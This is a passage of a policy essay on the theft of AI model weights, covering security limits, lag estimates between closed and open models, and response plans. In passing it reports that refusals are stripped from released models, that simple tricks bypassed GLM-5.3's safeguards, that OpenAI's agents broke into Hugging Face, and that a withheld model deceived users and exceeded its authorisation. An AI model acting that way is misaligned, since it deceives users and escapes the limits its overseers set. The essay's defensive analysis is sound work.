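Better protection is possible, but it would slow down research, because the people who improve a model work with its weights every day. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta lists the changes Rosen thinks are necessary, including cutting systems off from outside networks, checking suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access. The speaker in *Security*, a FAR.AI talk on data centres and model weights, says that researchers at AI developers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware, even laptops, but expects this to end.

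A developer can also make the weights slow to steal. Copying K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about three and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the building where the weights are stored to ten megabits per second, the same copy takes about two weeks, which leaves more time to notice the theft. This works only if the limit covers every network route out, and it doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

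Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks that the companies could do far more and that the government should require them to. Rosen wants the government to help as well, since it knows from classified sources what foreign hackers can do. A company that pays for level 5 on its own would fall behind competitors that don't, so requiring it of every company is probably more realistic.

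### "Open release has caused no catastrophe, so a leak wouldn't either"

People have been downloading capable open-weight models and removing their refusals for years, and no known catastrophe has followed. That record doesn't show that a leak of a closed model would be similarly harmless.

People have already used modified open-weight models to make child abuse images, which weakens the argument from these models' record. Even if no released model has caused a catastrophe, the conclusion follows only if the leaked model resembles the released ones in what it can do and in how it left the developer's control.

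The best closed models are usually more capable than open-weight models. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail them by six months to a year. The gap varies by task. Moonshot AI says that K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but CBS News reports that the company also says K3 did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. A leak of either closed model might add little to what open-weight models already offer for that kind of work, but a lot for another kind.

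A modest lead can matter a great deal in a long task. Suppose an attack has ten independent steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack in 0.8^10, or about 11%, of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in 0.95^10, or about 60%. These numbers are invented, and real attackers can often retry a failed step. Still, people with years of experience with the first model could think the second is much safer than it is.

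Closed models may have some abilities that no openly released model has. Gupta reports that, according to US officials, OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that can break some of the encryption protecting banks and government communications. The officials didn't say whether someone with only the models' weights could repeat the work. If someone could, what has happened with K3 and Llama doesn't help predict what a thief would do with the weights.

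Selection is a separate problem, because many developers have policies under which a model that crosses a danger threshold gets stricter safeguards or stays unreleased. Zhang gives the example of Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from the public because of concerns about cybersecurity. If developers openly release only the models they consider safe and keep the rest closed, the lack of harm from open models isn't evidence that the closed ones would be harmless if leaked.

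This objection is weaker for some developers. Several released leading open-weight models without reporting any test of what hostile fine-tuning could do to them. If a developer didn't check carefully, careful selection can't explain its models' good record. More likely, the models weren't yet capable of causing a catastrophe, so their record is no reassurance if a more capable model leaks.

Even if leaked models were exactly like released ones, we would have few releases to learn from. Suppose 30 leading models have been released and each had the same, independent chance p of leading to a catastrophe. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^30. If p is 9.5%, that is still about 5%, so by the usual statistical standard, 30 releases without a catastrophe cannot rule out a 9.5% risk for the next. The true risk may be far lower, but we can't conclude that from the count alone. The earlier releases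 could also still lead to a catastrophe, since people still have the weights and may find new uses for them.

Some leaks do add little to what open-weight models already offer. When Miqu leaked, Mistral called it an old model, and Mistral had made it from Llama 2, which anyone could already download. Zhang notes that in OpenAI's tests before the gpt-oss release, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on practical biology questions relevant to weapons. o3 was one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time, but leaking it that month would presumably have given people little new help with that kind of question. A developer can make the same comparison for any closed model, one dangerous task at a time, and should probably repeat it whenever a strong open-weight model comes out.

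### What open releases do predict about a leak

Once weights are public, people quickly remove the safeguards, as the author of the tool Heretic did with Gemma 4. There is little reason to expect a published leak's refusals to last much longer. Heretic might need changes to handle an unfamiliar design, and a very large model costs more to modify, though size alone didn't protect GLM-5.3.

Copies also spread too widely for anyone to retrieve them all. Companies with legal counsel would mostly avoid stolen files, and Hugging Face would presumably remove them, so a leaked model might never reach the download numbers of gpt-oss-120b. But LLaMA spread without an official download page and despite Meta's takedown requests. People who ignore such requests are also more likely to misuse the model.

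Neither prediction applies to a secret theft. Such a theft is unlike any open release or the LLaMA and Miqu leaks, so anyone estimating the risk has to rely on what is known about state hackers and the model itself.

Defenders would also gain less from a leak than from a release. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter in defence of open weights, partly because defenders can use them, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. But a hospital's security team can't easily build its defences on a stolen model, and may not want the legal risk of even testing one. Criminals wouldn't be held back by that risk. If the thief keeps the weights secret, the hospital can't use them at all.

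## What could a developer still guarantee after a leak?

The developer of a closed model can make promises that Moonshot AI can't about Kimi K3. For example, it can withdraw the model from everyone at once, and a person whose account it closes has no other way to use the model. But these promises hold only if nobody else has the weights.

Some developers have begun to write safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. By setting out each premise of such an argument, a developer can see which promises would no longer hold after a leak.

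### Removing one premise

Suppose a developer offers a closed model that could help people break into computer networks. Its argument might go like this:

1. The model could help an attacker do serious damage.
2. No unmonitored copy of the model exists, so every attacker has to use the developer's service.
3. The service blocks most attempts at an attack, and the developer bans the people behind them.
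4. The model will therefore cause little of this damage.

If someone steals the weights, premise 2 is false. Premise 3 may still be true, because the filters work as well as they did before the theft, but the conclusion no longer follows. The resulting damage is harm through ability.

The developer can still take the model off its own service, but honest customers would lose access while the thief's copy kept running. Banning an account doesn't stop the thief, who can run the model without one. The thief can also remove the model's trained refusals. Even if the developer has decided never to release the model, the thief can release it.

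If the thief publishes the weights, q in the earlier substitution formula rises to about 1, because the copy works as well as the original. If the thief keeps them secret, premise 2 is false for only one attacker, but that attacker may be a foreign intelligence service.

Suppose a hospital uses the same model, through the developer's service, to summarise patients' records. The hospital's own software checks every request for a record and can cancel the model's credentials. The guarantee that the model can't open a record without passing this check doesn't depend on premise 2, so it still holds after a leak.

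The leak affects this promise indirectly. The thief may have taken credentials along with the weights, and attackers can now practise on an exact copy, as they can with K3. The hospital should therefore not rely on a detection rate the developer measured before the leak.

A developer can't directly check that no unmonitored copy exists. It can only look for signs of theft, and the most capable thieves leave the fewest. Giving premise 2 a probability would be more honest. If the chance of an undetected theft is 3% a year (an invented figure), the chance that someone else has the weights after three years is about 9%. But by then the theft may hardly matter, because open-weight models may do everything the stolen one can.

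### Calculating the head start

The harm that a leak adds depends on how much earlier it makes an ability available without monitoring. Suppose a developer releases a closed model, and an open-weight model with the same ability would follow L months later. If the leak comes t months after the closed model's release, then:

head start = L − t, or zero if t is greater than L

A leak can also come before the release, because developers usually test a finished model before they sell it. In that case t is negative and the head start is longer than L.

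Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January, on an index that combines many tests. For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in July (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a slightly longer estimate.

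| Lag (L) | Leak 2 months before release | Leak 1 month after release | Leak 8 months after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (all abilities, May) | 6 months | 3 months | None |
| 4–7 months (hacking, July) | 6–9 months | 3–6 months | None |
| 6–7 months (hacking, October) | 8–9 months | 5–6 months | None |

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before everyone has similar abilities without the safeguards. A leak shortens that time by as many months as it speeds up the thief's access. If the leak comes one month after release, defenders have had one month to prepare for the thief, and if it comes before release, most of them have never used the model.

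The two ends of AISI's range come from different tests. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated company network, where a full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. A developer that worries mainly about long attacks should probably use the seven-month figure, although AISI considers the evidence for it weaker because it had fewer tests of that kind.

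### Where the calculation can go wrong

Published lags measure how long ago a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. By this measure, yaroslavvb (2026) finds in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2, with 51 points on a general index, was 3.4 months behind. The best closed model at the time had 60 points. After a leak, the developer wants to know how long open developers will need to reach that score, which the 3.4-month lag doesn't measure.

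Epoch's figures suggest that the wait could be much longer than the published lag of four months. The average gap on its index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. An open developer that improved at the same rate would need about eight and a half months to close the gap.

A sudden advance makes the problem worse. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models had arrived by September. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI, but they tested the model and found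 that, like Mythos Preview, it could build complete attacks on its own. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

Barry's estimate implies that GLM-5.3 had not quite caught up with Mythos Preview. If he is counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August, it matched closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. Both accounts may be right, since a model can build complete attacks without doing it as well as Mythos Preview does. For a particular danger, a developer should ask when an open-weight model will be good enough to cause it, which may be well before its scores match those of the best closed models.

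The lag can also be longer than average on the most dangerous tasks. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on 41 security flaws from the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but couldn't manage the hardest levels. Until an open-weight model manages them, nobody can measure L for those levels, but it is at least the time since a closed model first succeeded.

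The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't have trained on, and concludes that the public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. If the true lag is eight months instead of four, a leak one month after release gives a head start of seven months instead of three. The article also acknowledges that private tests may overstate the lag, because the people who run them often rent open-weight models from hosts that may serve them badly. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

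The formula also assumes that open developers publish as soon as they can. Abdullahi reported in August, in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, that Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished its safety work. Each month of delay like this would add a month to the head start from a leak. If every open developer refused to publish models with a certain ability, the leak would be the only unmonitored source of that ability, and the head start would have no fixed end. Caution by open developers therefore makes it more important that closed developers keep their weights safe.

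A thief who lacks the hardware to run the model gains nothing until he gets it. The price of each attack is a much smaller obstacle. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 at Z.AI's prices, and $85 with the closed models it compared. A published leak of a very large model may change little for people with only a home computer, because they can't run it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a home graphics card match the best models within a year or less, so these people will probably get the ability from smaller models.

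### Finding the theft and telling people

The head start begins at the theft, even if the developer discovers it later. If L is four months, the leak comes one month after release, and the developer takes another month to notice, a warning could help for only two more months.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI extended its monitoring of what models do with tools, and it now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a possible problem. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, for likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false and should otherwise pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. It might catch an agent that tries to copy the weights, but other alarms are needed to catch an employee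 who copies them to a hard drive.

Investigators also need records that the intruder couldn't change. In September OpenAI recommended keeping agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The same precaution would make sense for logs of who opens the weight files. If a criminal service appears with a suspiciously good model, the developer can compare the service's answers with those from its own copy, as customers do when they check a host. A match would prove that the weights have leaked, but the developer still wouldn't know how many people have them.

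Whether to announce a theft is a harder decision. A public warning gives possible victims time to prepare, and a company that knows the date of the theft can search its records for break-ins since then. But other criminals also learn from the warning that the weights are worth looking for, and the thief may act sooner or publish them. It seems sensible to tell the government and the operators of critical systems first, and the public soon afterwards. If the weights are already on a file-sharing network, silence mainly helps the people who have found them.

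### Protecting the developer's own copy

The developer should replace every credential the intruder may have accessed, including keys customers entrusted to it. This won't stop the intruder from using the stolen weights, which need no password to run, or any data already copied.

The developer should also reduce what its own copy can do, since attackers can now rehearse against identical weights. It could remove tools that few customers need, or require a person to approve payments and deletions. OpenAI took similar steps after the July attack. According to Help Net Security, it cut standing privileges (access an account keeps even when it doesn't need it), removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and isolated untrusted code more strictly. The work caused significant costs and delays in research. A developer whose weights had leaked would have to impose similar disruption on paying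 customers, and some of them would leave.

These measures protect the developer's customers from harm through access. They don't protect a company that has never used the model from an attack by the thief.

### Helping defenders

To protect people who aren't its customers, the developer has to help them fix their own systems. Anthropic did this without a leak when it first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. If someone had stolen the weights a month after the model was announced, they could have looked for the same flaws while much of that work was unfinished.

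After a leak, the developer could give many more defenders access to the model and relax the filters for those it has vetted. The filters would no longer restrict the thief, and they might block defenders in an emergency, as they blocked Hugging Face's investigators in July. The developer shouldn't remove the filters for everyone, though, because most criminals may still lack the stolen weights or the machines to run them.

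Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the repair, and publishing the repair can help attackers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of its security fixes before it sends out the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes for six recent Firefox releases. The model identified what each fix repaired and built an attack on browsers that hadn't yet been updated, for about $1,000 in computing. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files and steal saved passwords. A rush of repairs after a leak would show attackers where to look, so software makers would also have to shorten the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it.

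Some defenders can't move that fast. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous abilities openly, points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, is more hopeful because, he says, a system that stops one attack can stop millions of others. He is probably right about flaws in common software, where one repair protects everybody who installs it. But a hospital whose old equipment no longer gets updates may gain very little from three months' warning.

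### Do developers have written plans for lost weights?

Most published safety policies concern what a developer does with its own copies of a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies and defines them as protocols for keeping the risks of developing and deploying models acceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" abilities until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the next level, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI could keep both commitments while a thief ran the same model without any safeguards.

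OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, covers how the company assesses and reduces the risks of models it has deployed to the public and some it uses internally. A model stolen during testing may not yet belong to either group. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety rules and tightening permissions on its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

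OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases, a likely place for a leak plan, cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks, and not deployment. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists their main headings, which include pausing a run, returning to an earlier version, the risks that remain after all safeguards, and public disclosure of incidents. Pausing or reverting affects only OpenAI's own copy. An estimate of the chance that someone already has the weights would fit under the heading on remaining risks.

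By November OpenAI was using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes protections for three stages: research, use by employees and release to the public. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. These measures make it harder for a model to send out its own weights, but the safeguards in all three stages work on copies that OpenAI runs.

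Developers may also have confidential plans for responding to a theft. Secrecy would be reasonable, since the plans could help a thief, but some parts could safely be public. A developer could commit to telling the government about a suspected theft within a fixed number of days. It could also publish the results of tests on the model with the filters off and the refusals removed, like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

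A model that a developer decides not to release needs this as much as any other. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which it deceived users and went beyond what they had authorised. According to thezvi, the company hopes to train later models from the same base, so it presumably still has the weights. Such a model has no release date to use in the formula, so the developer would have to estimate directly when an open-weight model will match it.

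### Is it better to spend the money on preventing theft?

Someone could object that this planning distracts from preventing leaks. None of the responses would retrieve the weights, while preventing the theft would avoid the damage. A company might also become careless about security if it believed it could manage the consequences.

A rough calculation partly supports the objection. Suppose a theft has a 10% chance of happening and would do 100 units of damage, so the expected damage is 10 units. Security that halves the chance reduces this to 5, while a response plan that avoids a fifth of the damage reduces it to 8. Both together reduce it to 4. These numbers are invented, but prevention will usually reduce the damage more, because the plan takes effect only after the thief has the model.

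The plan is still worth having if it takes little work. Deciding in advance whom to warn and which credentials to replace takes a few people a few weeks, whereas security that could stop a determined state would cost a lot of money and slow research. Leading developers also admit they don't have such security yet, so they can't treat theft as a remote possibility.

Much of the work is useful even without a theft. Based on the lags above, open-weight models will match the closed model's present abilities in several months or perhaps a year. Hospitals and software makers have to prepare for that anyway, and once Anthropic's partners repair a flaw, neither a thief nor GLM-5.3's users can exploit it.

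The objection is strongest where defenders can't do much with a warning. A software maker can repair a flaw in weeks, but a head start of three to six months is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. If a developer's tests suggest that a model without its filters would give real help in making a biological weapon, a response plan would prevent little of the damage, so the developer should put nearly all of its effort into preventing theft of the weights.
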